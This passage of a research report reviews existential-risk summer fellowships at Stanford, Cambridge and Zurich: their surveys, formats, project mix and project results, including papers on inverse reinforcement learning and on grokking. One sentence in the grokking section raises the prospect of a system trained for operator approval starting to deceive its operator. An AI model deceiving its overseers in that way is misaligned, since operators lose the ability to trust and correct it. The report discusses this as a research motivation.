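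The best record of what talks and reading groups added comes from the 2023 Cambridge program, run by ERA. It held 34 speaker events in eight weeks and began with a two-day workshop on studying existential risk, including a session on how to review the literature. On average, fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 but their gain in research skills at 7.1. ERA found that fellows with broad projects got more out of the events than those with narrow ones. A general talk is unlikely to help someone with the specific method their project needs.

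Fellows' main complaint was that ERA organized events at the last minute. One gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organization. ERA also added a research manager for each fellow, who according to Shiralkar met them every week to discuss their project and career. This gave fellows someone else to turn to if their mentor was unhelpful. Fellows had to submit an abstract in the first week and present their progress in the fifth, so the organizers were likely to notice early if a project was going wrong.

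In 2022 a few fellows thought poor organization had wasted a lot of their time. One at CERI estimated 200 hours, which would be half of a ten-week summer at 40 hours a week, and three at CHERI estimated between 30 and 100 hours. The CERI fellow rated their gain in research skill 1 out of 10 but their enjoyment of the program 7. The survey's author suspected that some people had misread the question and estimated how much time they could have saved under perfect conditions.

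### Did remote fellows miss out?

Fellows who were remote throughout made fewer connections than the others. In the joint survey, fellows reported how many people in their program they would feel comfortable asking for a career-related favor, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, and how many they expected to stay in touch with.

| | Fully remote | Partly in person | Fully in person |
|---|---|---|---|
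| Would ask for a career favor | 4 people | About 10 | About 10 |
| Expected to stay in touch with | 2 people | About 5 | About 5 |
| Felt part of the same community | Significantly less | High | High |
| Enjoyed the program | Least | In between | Most |

These differences are large, but nobody assigned fellows to a format at random. Almost everyone at CERI was fully in person, and almost everyone at CHERI was partly in person. Only SERI had many fellows in each of the three groups. So comparing remote fellows with everyone else largely means comparing some of SERI's fellows with those of the Cambridge and Swiss programs, which chose different people and treated them differently.

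Comparing remote and in-person fellows within SERI would be fairer, but still imperfect. SERI took applicants from abroad only as remote fellows, and they might have made fewer contacts for other reasons, such as living in a distant time zone. Other fellows may have chosen to work remotely because they were less interested in meeting people. The number of fellows in each format is also uncertain, because SERI's two counts disagree.

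The remote group in the survey was also small. If SERI's share of the 50 final responses matched its share of all fellows, about 21 came from SERI, and if those were split evenly between the three formats, about seven were fully remote. One unusually sociable person among seven could raise the average by one or two contacts. That wouldn't close a gap of six, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

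Being remote still very likely made it harder to get to know people. All three measures of connection support this, and the explanation is obvious, since people who share an office or a kitchen talk without having to arrange it. It also fits ERA's experience in 2023, when many fellows rated their contact with one another as the most important part of the summer.

More surprisingly, the partly in-person fellows did well. CHERI had wanted to test whether a short time together would provide most of the benefit of a whole summer, and for contacts and belonging it apparently did. This comparison is mostly between CHERI and CERI, so it too could reflect differences between the programs. But CHERI had deliberately accepted some people who were new to the field, and they would be likely to know fewer people and feel less at home. Its fellows still did about as well as CERI's, which somewhat strengthens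 the case for a short period together.

Fellows generally enjoyed the programs a lot, rating them around 8 or 9 out of 10, but CERI's average was about a point higher than the other two. Fully in-person fellows also gave ratings about a point higher than partly in-person fellows, and the gap with remote fellows was larger. Living together all summer may well be more fun than meeting for a week, but CERI's fellows also had free meals, a room in a college and trips, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the format. The differences between programs had already appeared by mid-summer, so a good final week does not explain them. Women enjoyed the programs as much as men did, felt as much a part of them, and could ask as many people for favors.

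For a program with little money, a week together looks like good value, because it avoids most of the cost of housing people for a whole summer. CHERI nevertheless moved to a fully in-person program, announcing eight weeks in Geneva for 2023. It then became Pivotal Research and held the next program in London. ERA, in Cambridge, kept some remote places. It thought remote fellows gained a lot from its events, many of which were online and cost almost nothing. Remote fellows can evidently learn from a speaker, but they may not get to know the other people listening.

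### Working alone or in teams

Most fellows worked alone. CERI had told applicants they might be able to join a group project, but only two of the 19 projects in its symposium had more than one fellow. Both were pairs working on biological risks.

Many fellows in the joint survey thought that working in a team would have improved their research and made the summer more enjoyable. Many others had mixed feelings or no strong preference, and fewer preferred to work alone. No one who had worked in a team thought they would have got more done, or had more fun, alone.

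The survey's author concluded that having more fellows work in teams would be very worthwhile. The evidence for this is thin, since few fellows had tried it and those who did may have been the people most likely to enjoy it. Fellows who worked alone had to imagine what a partner would be like, and presumably pictured someone competent and interested in the same question. A bad partner would be harder to avoid than a bad mentor, because a fellow might see the mentor for an hour a week and the partner every day. Still, a partner could be especially useful to a remote fellow, who would then have at least one other person in the program to talk to regularly.

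## What share of the projects was about AI alignment?

About one project in six concerned alignment, judging by SERI's 2021 project list and CERI's 2022 list, the only two that allow a count. Roughly 30% to 45% concerned AI in any form, depending on how broadly one counts. The lists cover 28 projects by about 30 of the roughly 180 people who held a fellowship over the three summers. They are fairly strong evidence for Cambridge in 2022 but much weaker evidence for the programs as a whole.

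### What counts as an alignment project

Each project counts once, under its main question. Alignment covers how to make AI systems pursue their designers' goals and why they might not. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and incentives around AI. A separate class, "AI in another risk", covers projects that were mainly about another danger, such as nuclear war, but treated AI as one of its possible causes.

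Using machine learning as a tool does not make a project AI alignment research. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney considered machine-learning methods for screening DNA orders, but they were concerned about an engineered virus, so their project counts as biological.

CERI drew nearly the same line between alignment and governance. *Introduction to the CERI Summer Research Fellowship* classed as alignment the ways an AI system could end up with the wrong goals. People might communicate their intentions badly, or the system might develop instrumental goals, which are pursued as a means to something else. Alignment also included methods of controlling a system whose goals had gone wrong. Governance covered the economic and political conditions of AI development, the misuse of advanced AI, and AI's interactions with other dangerous technologies. That last item is broader than the rule above and could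 include a study of AI in nuclear weapons systems.

The 2022 count starts from the categories CERI gave its own projects. SERI did not categorize its featured projects from 2021, so the count for that year relies only on their titles. Because two of the titles are ambiguous, SERI's figures are ranges.

### The two lists

| Main subject | SERI 2021 (9 featured projects) | CERI 2022 (19 symposium projects) |
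|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1–2 (11–22%) | 3 (16%) |
| AI governance | 1–2 (11–22%) | 3 (16%) |
| AI in another risk | 0 | 2 (11%) |
| **All projects involving AI** | 2–4 (22–44%) | 8 (42%) |
| Other risks only | 5–7 (56–78%) | 11 (58%) |

The CERI list is the better of the two. It covers 21 of the 24 fellows, and Aldred arranged it by cause area. He put three projects under technical AI risk and three under AI governance, so six of the 19 projects (32%) were in the AI section. Biological and nuclear risks had four projects each, climate change had two, and the "misc and meta" stream had three.

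One of the three technical projects may not have been about alignment. Pranav Gade studied "infrastructure considerations" for advanced machine-learning systems, which could mean their security or hardware rather than their goals. Without his project, the alignment count would fall to two, or 11% of all projects.

Aldred listed two more projects that involved AI under other streams. Jim Buhler, in the misc and meta stream, studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems that cannot causally affect one another. Peter Rautenbach, in the nuclear stream, studied machine learning in nuclear command. Counting Buhler's project raises the AI total from six to seven, or 37%, and counting both raises it to eight, or 42%.

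Buhler's project is harder to classify than Rautenbach's. Two AI systems could each do exactly what their designers wanted and still come into conflict, so preventing conflict is a different problem from alignment as defined here. But the two problems are close, and counting his project as alignment would give four out of 19, or 21%. According to CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), Rautenbach combined nuclear risk theory with the literature on AI safety, but he wanted to prevent the use of nuclear weapons.

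A third project might belong with these. Nathan Barnard studied how "transformative technologies" affect nuclear deterrence. If AI was one of those technologies, nine of the 19 projects (47%) involved AI.

Alignment's share at CERI was therefore between 11% and 21%, depending on how two borderline projects are classified. The three fellows missing from the list add a little uncertainty. Between three and six of the 24 fellows (13% to 25%) worked on alignment, depending on how many of those three did.

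### Stanford's nine featured projects

SERI's 2021 projects clearly included alignment work, on multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, and governance work, on China's AI policy. The first counts as alignment because inferring what people want is a step toward building systems that pursue it.

The two ambiguous titles in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's list are "Learning to Give Advice from User Feedback in the Wild" and "Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races". The first suggests a system that uses people's reactions to learn how to advise them. Researchers use human feedback to align AI systems, but companies also use it to improve their products. The second was probably about AI, since races to build it are a standard worry in AI governance. However, the same reasoning could apply to other technologies.

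Judging by their titles, the remaining five projects were not about AI. Two were about biological risks, one on an outbreak of bird flu that could spread between people and the other on the safety of engineered communities of microbes. A third was about nuclear risk and public opinion in India. The fourth covered diets for a world with suddenly reduced sunlight, and the fifth covered ecosystems altered by human activity.

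The list has only nine projects, so each one changes the result by 11 percentage points. How SERI selected them is a larger concern. If the organizers wanted to show the program's breadth, they would have picked a few projects from each cause area, which would hide the dominance of any one area. If SERI also had graduate students in machine learning that summer, their work would be missing from this undergraduate list, and the true share of alignment projects could be higher. But finished technical projects may have been easier to feature than inconclusive policy studies, which would make alignment look more common than it was. The list shows that SERI supported alignment research in 2021, but it is a poor basis for estimating alignment's share of the projects.

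### The cohorts without a count

Only scattered examples of projects are available for SERI's first summer. Founders Pledge mentions two, a study of the "nuclear hotline" and a forecast of AI "takeoff" speeds, or how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The forecast doesn't fit neatly under alignment or governance, since it concerned the pace of change rather than how to control AI systems or who should regulate them. The Stanford Daily reported plans for 10 to 20 projects in 2020, so the forecast alone would have been 5% to 10% of the total.

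CERI put its first cohort's talks on the same YouTube channel as those from 2022, but the channel may not be a complete record. Five of the 19 talks from 2022 were unavailable, and three of those were about AI: Gade's, Buhler's and Somsubhro Bagchi's on the EU's AI Act. Counting only the available talks would have reduced AI's share, including Rautenbach's project, from 42% to 36%. If CERI withheld talks for similar reasons in 2021, a count of the videos could also miss AI projects from that year, and with ten fellows, a single omission would noticeably change the share.

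SERI's 2022 cohort was larger than CERI's, but its mix of subjects is less clear. In the Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, an assistant organizer in Berkeley described about 30 projects across different cause areas and named biosecurity, climate change, AI safety and nuclear risk as the most common subjects in the field. This shows that SERI still covered several risks, but not how many projects dealt with each.

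CHERI is the largest gap, with no public project list for either of its first two summers. It told applicants for its next program that it was especially keen to host people working on governance, because of its close connections with policy organizations, though it also expected to take several fellows with more technical questions (CHERI, 2023). If it had the same preference in 2021 and 2022, its alignment share might have been lower than CERI's. But the preference was for work on governance of all global catastrophic risks, not only AI, and CHERI wrote the announcement after both summers were over.

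The joint survey came closest to covering all three programs. Fellows gave their cause area in the final questionnaire, and a chart shows their answers by program. The chart leaves out at least 28 of the 78 fellows (36%) because the question appeared only in that questionnaire. Fellows also labeled their own work, so someone like Rautenbach could reasonably have answered either nuclear risk or AI. The chart is a rough guide to the respondents, but it cannot replace a list of projects.

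### CERI expected more AI projects

Before applications closed in April 2022, CERI's organizers expected around ten fellows to work on AI safety. They used that term for both alignment and governance, so the comparable figure is all six fellows in the symposium's AI section, not just the three in its technical half.

The three fellows who are not on the symposium list could bring the total to nine, close to the forecast, and adding Buhler would make ten. Rautenbach might also qualify under CERI's broad description of governance, because he studied how AI interacts with another dangerous technology. The shortfall could therefore have been anywhere from zero to four fellows.

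Ten fellows would have been 42% of the final cohort, and the eight projects that involved AI in any way were also 42% of those at the symposium. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that the organizers roughly anticipated the level of interest in AI. They may not have anticipated that some of it would appear in the nuclear and miscellaneous streams. They made the forecast to attract applicants, before they knew who would apply, and did not say how many of the ten they expected to work on alignment.

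### What the fellows feared most

Fellows were considerably more worried about AI than their choice of projects suggests. In the joint survey, they ranked the greatest existential risks to human civilization at the start and end of summer 2022. AI was clearly the most common first choice both times, while climate change fell over the summer. The pattern held but was weaker when the survey's author also gave points for lower places in the ranking.

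The result for AI is robust, since it appeared in both questionnaires and under both ways of scoring. The fall for climate change is less certain. Many fellows answered only one of the two questionnaires, so some of the change could come from who responded rather than from changes of mind. Fellows answered in their own words, and the author sometimes had to merge similar answers or break ties at random. The programs were built around AI, biological, nuclear and climate risks, which may have encouraged fellows to name those four.

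It is easy to overstate the gap between fellows' fears and their projects. A fellow who worried about AI could have studied either alignment or governance, so CERI's 32% is a fairer comparison than its 16%. The survey also combined all three programs, while the only usable project count from that summer is CERI's. A fellow could also reasonably rank AI first and work on pandemics, since someone with a biology degree might do much more good there, particularly if many other people are already working on AI.

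Still, at least 11 of CERI's 24 fellows spent the summer on projects that do not seem to have involved AI. Several explanations are possible, some much better supported than others.

### Why more of them did not work on alignment

The best-documented reason is that the organizers wanted a range of subjects. CERI recruited for each of the main risks in a separate stream. *Climate Change Overview*, published by CERI, presented the climate stream as a way to develop research on climate change as an existential and global catastrophic risk. CERI therefore had a reason to accept an excellent climate applicant even if it could have taken an alignment applicant instead. There is no sign that CERI set quotas, though, and AI was the largest category at the symposium. The streams help explain why AI did not take most of the places, but not why it might have fallen short of ten.

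Later programs show how much the choice of streams can affect the share of AI projects. Pivotal, CHERI's successor, offered only AI-related subjects in 2025, including the overlap between AI and biology (*Applications Open*, 2025). SERI kept a broader scope, and its notice for the 2026 fellowship still gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples alongside AI.

CERI also gave people interested in AI a reason to choose something else. *Nuclear Risk Overview*, its introduction to the nuclear stream, acknowledged that people suited to nuclear research would probably also suit AI strategy and governance. But it argued that a nuclear project could still be worthwhile because so few people in the existential-risk community worked on the subject, about a dozen full-time by the author's count. A nuclear project could also prepare someone for a later career in AI governance, though the author recommended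 this route only to some aspiring governance researchers, and not to those who could already get a job in the field.

This argument may have moved a few people from AI governance to the nuclear stream, and Rautenbach's and perhaps Barnard's projects show how much the two subjects overlapped. It is less likely to have drawn people away from alignment, because a student who wanted to train neural networks would get little relevant practice from studying deterrence.

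Fellows' training plausibly explains why so few projects were about alignment in particular, since much of the technical work requires programming and machine learning, but the evidence is indirect. SERI's suggested research questions for applicants included sections on climate studies, China studies, economics, synthetic biology, political science, psychology, public policy and sociology as well as machine learning. Students from most of these fields could more easily study AI governance or another risk than do technical alignment work. SERI also warned in its guide that ten weeks was not enough to work out how humanity should govern all of AI. Ten weeks is also short for someone who must learn machine learning before starting a project.

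Two of CERI's 2022 fellows fit this explanation. In profiles of former fellows, ERA describes Catherine Brewer, who researched AI and state surveillance, as a student of philosophy, politics and economics. Sarah Weiler, who wrote an overview of nuclear risk, was taking a master's degree in international relations. But ERA chose which fellows to profile and warned that they were not a representative sample, so a list of all the fellows' degrees would be far more informative.

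Applicants' own interests probably mattered most in SERI's first year. According to Mittal's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction*, the program ran remotely from 22 June to 28 August 2020, and applicants had to propose the risks they wanted to investigate. The number of alignment projects therefore depended partly on how many applicants proposed to study AI. By 2022, many fellows ranked AI as the top risk, so a lack of concern about AI is a less convincing explanation for that year.

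A shortage of alignment mentors could have had the same effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The projects CERI accepted were well supported, with five mentors for three technical AI projects and three for the three governance projects. However, CERI could hardly accept more alignment projects than its mentors could supervise, so a shortage would be visible mainly among the applicants it turned down. CERI did not publish how many of them wanted to work on alignment or whether it had mentors for them.

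Finally, people who wanted to work on AI had other programs to choose from. GovAI ran a three-month fellowship that summer entirely for AI governance, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022). PIBBSS, a research initiative that applies the study of intelligent behavior in nature to AI safety, also held its first fellowship in 2022, going by its *Retrospective* on the second fellowship, held the following year. People at SERI had also started a separate mentorship program for alignment, which was the most direct competitor for alignment researchers. These programs could have taken some of the strongest AI applicants. But CERI had about 650 applications for 24 places, so it could have lost many candidates and still had enough to fill a larger AI stream.

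## What did the AI projects study and find?

Little is public about most of the AI projects beyond their titles, but two pieces of alignment research are available in full. One is a Stanford fellow's review of methods for inferring what people want from how they interact. The other, which very probably grew out of a Cambridge project, is a paper on why neural networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have memorized their training data.

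### Inferring goals from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes someone's behavior and infers the reward function that person seems to be maximizing, which it can then use to guide its own actions. The approach appeals to alignment researchers because people find it hard to write down everything they care about.

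*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviewed attempts to infer the goals of several people at once from their behavior. Any such method has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals, and the early ones assumed that people did so perfectly. Bergerson lists SERI as their affiliation and thanks Tamay Besiroglu for his mentorship.

Bergerson used the Allais paradox, which involves only one person making two choices, to illustrate the problem. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most take the chance at $5 million.

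Let u(1) and u(5) be the values someone puts on $1 million and $5 million, and let getting $0 have a value of 0. If that person maximizes expected value and takes the certain million, 0.11 × u(1) must be greater than 0.10 × u(5). The second choice requires the opposite. An observer who assumes perfect rationality therefore can't find any values that explain both choices, even though the people making them presumably just want money.

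With two people, the observer may find an answer that is wrong. Bergerson's paper includes a game in which two drivers approach a crossroads from perpendicular streets, and each decides whether to stop or go. Each driver's payoffs are:

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stops | 4 | 1 |
| Driver goes | 5 | 0 |

Suppose both drivers go because each misjudged what the other would do. An observer sees them both go and knows every payoff except the 0 for a collision. The observer makes the standard assumption in game theory that players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own choice. Stopping would have been worth 1 to either driver, so under this assumption a collision must be worth at least 1. The observer wrongly concludes that the drivers like crashing at least as much as letting the other car pass.

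Allowing for mistakes solves this case. The most popular way, the maximum entropy framework, makes the probability of a choice proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Better choices are therefore more likely but never certain. A driver who knows that the other car will go would stop 73% of the time (e¹ divided by e¹ + e⁰) and go 27% of the time. The observer can see an occasional crash and still correctly infer that crashing is worth 0.

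But some mistakes are systematic. Suppose a driver always expects the other car to stop, but it always goes. The driver thinks going is worth 5 and stopping 4, and so goes 73% of the time. An observer who allows for random errors, but assumes the driver knows the other car will go, will badly misjudge the driver's goals. To explain how often the driver goes, the observer will infer that the driver values a collision at 2, twice the value of stopping when the other car goes.

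### What the Stanford review concluded

Bergerson found that researchers dealt with random and systematic errors mainly by extending maximum entropy. In one simulated game, where two players control a ball on a beam, the method recovered the players' goals reliably when they cooperated, but when they competed its results got worse once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels. The method also has to sum over every way a game could go, which is feasible only for small games.

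A more ambitious method estimated how deeply each person reasoned about the other, ranging from ignoring the other's thinking to considering what the other expected them to do. Its developers tested it on real data from drivers forced to merge. They assumed each driver's depth of reasoning stayed constant, but the data suggested it fluctuated at first, while the drivers competed to go ahead. Bergerson thought modeling particular biases was promising but warned that a wrong model of a bias could distort the inference.

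The second half of the review covered alternatives to Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players can respond to a shared signal, such as a traffic light. If one driver stops at a red light while the other goes on green, and each is equally likely to get the green, each driver's average payoff is 3. If both instead decide independently by tossing a coin, which is a Nash equilibrium in this game, the average is 2.5. Computers can also generally find a correlated equilibrium much faster than a Nash equilibrium.

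The correlated equilibrium is less of an improvement as a model of imperfect people than the review implies, though. It still assumes that neither driver could gain by ignoring the signal, so it would not explain two drivers who crash because they misread each other. The test results Bergerson cited do not favor it either. On two small grid worlds, a method that assumed a correlated equilibrium recovered the rewards almost perfectly, but one that assumed a Nash equilibrium had no error. Real people would be a harder test than these grid worlds. The researchers who ran the tests suggested that the two methods might have performed about equally well because there was no noise.

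The evidence was better for equilibria that allow for players' errors. One method assumed that players keep responding to each other imperfectly, with better responses more likely. In a navigation task, the rewards it learned had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true ones, compared with 0.79 for an older method. In a competitive game of keep-away, the figures were 0.72 and 0.54. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the choice of equilibrium may not explain all of the improvement. A related approach matched the routes of drivers looking for passengers much more closely than two baselines did. Its error scores in two trials were 0.22 and 0.33, while the baselines scored 0.94 or more.

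Bergerson proposed looking for an equilibrium that combined this tolerance of errors with recursion, in which players keep updating their strategies as they watch one another. Bergerson did not build or test one. The paper is a literature review that ends with a suggestion for further research, which is a sensible scope for a ten-week project. Most of its evidence comes from simulated games with a few players.

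Specialists already knew about the problem. Wang and Klabjan's *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018), one of the works Bergerson reviewed, had dropped the assumption of perfect play but still required the players to be doing "decently well". A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), took a different route from the one Bergerson suggested. It returned to a single task and assumed that the observer could watch one perfect expert and several worse ones. If the observer knows the most that each worse expert can fall short by, the observer can rule out reward functions under which that expert would fall short by more. This is useful in a laboratory, but nobody can say in advance how far an ordinary driver is from perfect.

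### Learning from users

"Learning to Give Advice from User Feedback in the Wild", a project the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative featured in 2021, seems to have no public text, and its question, method and results are unknown. This is a pity, because by 2025 much of the practical interest had moved to learning what people want from their conversations with chatbots. There is no evidence that the project influenced later work with similar aims.

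That later work shows that the subject remained hard. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on conversations with users instead of on feedback from paid annotators. One of their methods used a user's complaint or correction to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the feedback implicit in two large collections of chat logs was useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. A frustrated reply may mean that the answer was wrong, or that the user asked the wrong question. The crossroads game had the same ambiguity, since a crash could mean strange goals or an ordinary mistake.

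### Why some networks learn late

Researchers train a neural network on one set of examples and test it on another. A network that has merely memorized its training examples will fail the test, a problem known as overfitting. Two discoveries contradicted the usual expectation that once a network has started to overfit, making it larger or training it longer will only worsen its test results.

In double descent, test performance improves, gets worse as the network overfits, and then improves again. This can happen as the network gets larger or as training continues. In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while doing no better than chance on test examples. After a long period of further training with no apparent effect, its test accuracy climbs to 100%.

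Six months after CERI's 2022 symposium, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that the two phenomena have the same cause. The paper is very likely related to Alexander Davies's CERI project, though some of the work may have come later. It does not mention CERI, but Davies had studied surprising generalization there that summer, and the other lead author, Lauro Langosco, was his mentor. The acknowledgments also list a "Nathan Bernard", who may be Nathan Barnard, another fellow that summer.

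Davies and colleagues described training as a competition between three kinds of pattern. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is quick to learn and also works on new examples. An overfitting pattern takes a little longer to learn and works only on the training set. The third kind is slow to learn but generalizes well, and training eventually favors it. Double descent occurs when the heuristic is good, so test performance rises early, falls as overfitting takes over, and recovers once the slow pattern is learned. Grokking occurs when the heuristic is nearly useless, so the early rise disappears and only the late recovery is visible.

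They turned this into a simple mathematical model in which a pattern's probability of getting a training example right at time t follows an S-shaped curve, p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b))). The parameter b sets when the pattern develops, α sets how fast, and γ is the highest probability it reaches. The network gets a training example right if any of its patterns does, so with three patterns its training accuracy is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

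Each pattern also has a score, g, for how well it works on new examples. When several patterns fit the same example, the model averages their scores, unless one is "preferred", in which case only that one counts. Suppose the heuristic and the slow pattern always generalize (g = 1), the overfitting pattern never does (g = 0), and the slow pattern is preferred. The overfitting pattern eventually fits every training example. For double descent, let the heuristic fit 60% of examples and the slow pattern 80%. For grokking, let the heuristic fit none and the slow pattern all of them.

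| Patterns learned so far | Double descent: training | Double descent: test | Grokking: training | Grokking: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Test accuracy halves in the second row because the heuristic now shares its examples with the overfitting pattern. The same equations produce both phenomena, and only the strength of two patterns has changed. But without the preference for the slow pattern, the network in the grokking column would finish with a test accuracy of 50%. The model assumes that training favors patterns that generalize and does not explain why.

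### The experiments on division

A model with this many adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so its predictions are a better test than its fit. Davies and colleagues reasoned that if grokking and double descent are the same thing, then grokking, like double descent, should also happen as networks get larger, though nobody had shown this before.

They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to divide whole numbers modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Their standard network had two layers and a width of 128, which they then varied, and they typically trained it for 400,000 steps.

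As predicted, among networks trained for 400,000 steps, larger ones could fit the training set but failed the test, and still larger ones passed it. As network size increased, test loss, a measure of error, fell, rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the training set, and then fell again.

They also found a heuristic of the kind their model required. Early in training, the networks learned that zero divided by anything is zero. This easy rule is always right and briefly lifted test accuracy above chance. Accuracy on the other test questions then fell below chance as the networks memorized their training examples. This makes sense because, for any nonzero dividend, each divisor gives a different answer, so an answer memorized for one divisor is wrong for all the others. The same small rise in accuracy was visible in the original 2022 grokking experiment, but its researchers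 had not commented on it.

This is good evidence that grokking and double descent can occur together. It is weaker evidence that they always share a cause, because the experiments used one kind of arithmetic and very small networks. One discrepancy is that weight decay, a technique that discourages large weights, makes grokking happen sooner, but earlier studies of double descent had found that it could prevent networks from learning slow patterns. Davies and colleagues suggested that weight decay mainly hinders memorization in grokking, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

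The researchers hoped the work would help with safety, because a developer who understood how networks generalize might be able to predict whether a system trained to win its operator's approval would start deceiving the operator once it could. They also saw a risk that a better theory of learning could help people build dangerous systems faster, though their experiment on division was a long way from either outcome. They tentatively defended the work on the grounds that people could probably build human-level AI without such a theory but would probably need one to make it safe.

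### What became of the theory

Researchers had already proposed several explanations of grokking when Davies was at CERI. *Omnigrok*, which appeared in October 2022, listed proposals that attributed it to slowly forming internal representations, a quirk of certain training algorithms, or a random walk through possible networks. Its own explanation focused on the overall size of a network's weights.

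Later papers continued to link grokking and double descent but explained the connection differently. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) described a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, whose outcome depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. In this account, double descent appears only when data is fairly scarce. With more data, larger networks simply do better. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured the complexity a network uses on training examples and on test examples. The two measurements diverged in both double descent and grokking, which suggested that grokking might be a shift into harmless overfitting, where the network has memorized its data but still generalizes.

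The question was still open in January 2026. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) concluded that no existing work fully explained double descent, and looked for a new mechanism in data with wrong labels. The existing explanations it covered included differences in learning speed, which Davies and colleagues had proposed in the Cambridge paper. That paper probably began as a student's summer project.

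### Races between states

"Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races", a governance project from SERI's 2021 list, may have led to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which would make it the governance project with the most technical follow-up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thanked SERI for financial and logistical support but did not say that the paper came from the fellowship, and it is mainly about what rivals know of each other, not treaties.

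In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology such as advanced AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. More safety means less speed. If two equally capable states both choose 0.8 and get nothing from a rival's success, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.4. When small leads matter a great deal (a "decisiveness" of 5 in the model), a state that cuts its safety to 0.6 raises its chance of winning to 73% and its payoff to 0.44, while the risk of disaster rises from 20% to about 35%. When leads matter less (a decisiveness of 1), the same cut reduces its payoff to 0.33, so it has no reason to make it.

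Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicly revealing each state's capabilities can reduce the danger, because a state that learns it is far behind may try less hard. It can also increase the danger, because states that learn they are nearly level may abandon safety. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and researchers were still citing it in 2026. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) asked whether self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) dealt with how to verify that states are holding back. These are practical versions of the same problem, but using the model to settle them would require an estimate of how decisive the real race is.

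Catherine Brewer's project more clearly came out of the CERI fellowship. According to CSER, Brewer used the history of similar technologies to predict how AI would change state surveillance over the next 15 years, and asked whether better technology could preserve the benefits of surveillance with less harm to privacy. Brewer also modeled what leads governments to adopt such tools, according to a profile of former CERI fellows. Neither description gives the project's conclusions.

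### Machine learning in nuclear command

Peter Rautenbach drew on existing research to examine what could go wrong if nuclear powers used machine learning to detect attacks and advise leaders. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022), an article from the month the fellowship ended, he accepted that AI might reduce human error and bias but worried that its own flaws could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". A system can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a situation is unlike those in its training data. Because there has been little nuclear war to learn from, much of that data would have to come from simulations.

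Rautenbach also worried that officers who trusted their computers more might lose the doubt that he thought had helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles with high confidence, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The worry is plausible, but a few famous near misses cannot show how often doubt helps, and human mistakes have also caused false alarms. According to CSER, he recommended further research, and training for operators of early-warning systems so that they understand the limits of AI.

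In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed part of the problem by agreeing that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomed the non-binding agreement but warned that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. This was essentially Rautenbach's concern, that a person can make the final decision and still be badly misled. Nuclear and AI experts were still discussing the risks and benefits at a meeting in February 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025).

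### The projects without results

Tim Farrelly's CERI project, "Developing an 'empathy mechanism' for AI Agents", had three mentors and sounds like alignment work. It may have aimed to make an AI system consider how its actions affect others, but this is a guess, because Aldred gave only the title in his list of symposium talks. No alignment project with a public write-up has been found from either of CHERI's first two summers.

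Five talks were missing from CERI's symposium recordings: the three AI talks, Nathan Barnard's on nuclear deterrence, and Kirke Joamets's on outbreaks of "super pests" that could threaten the world's food. Aldred did not say which talks CERI withheld because the information could do harm and which were missing for other reasons.

Someone might withhold a talk on how pests could destroy crops because the information is dangerous, but it is harder to see a danger in Somsubhro Bagchi's talk on complying with the EU's AI Act. Bagchi may have preferred not to be on YouTube, or the work may have been unfinished. Fellows whose talks are unavailable may still have published something.

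CERI mainly meant the program to prepare fellows for more valuable careers, so by its own standard the missing results mattered less than they would at a research institute. That aim is reasonable for people trying research for the first time, who could learn a great deal even from a failed project. But it makes the program harder to judge than one assessed by its papers, because a summer's effect on a career may take years to appear and is difficult to separate from what the fellow would have done anyway.

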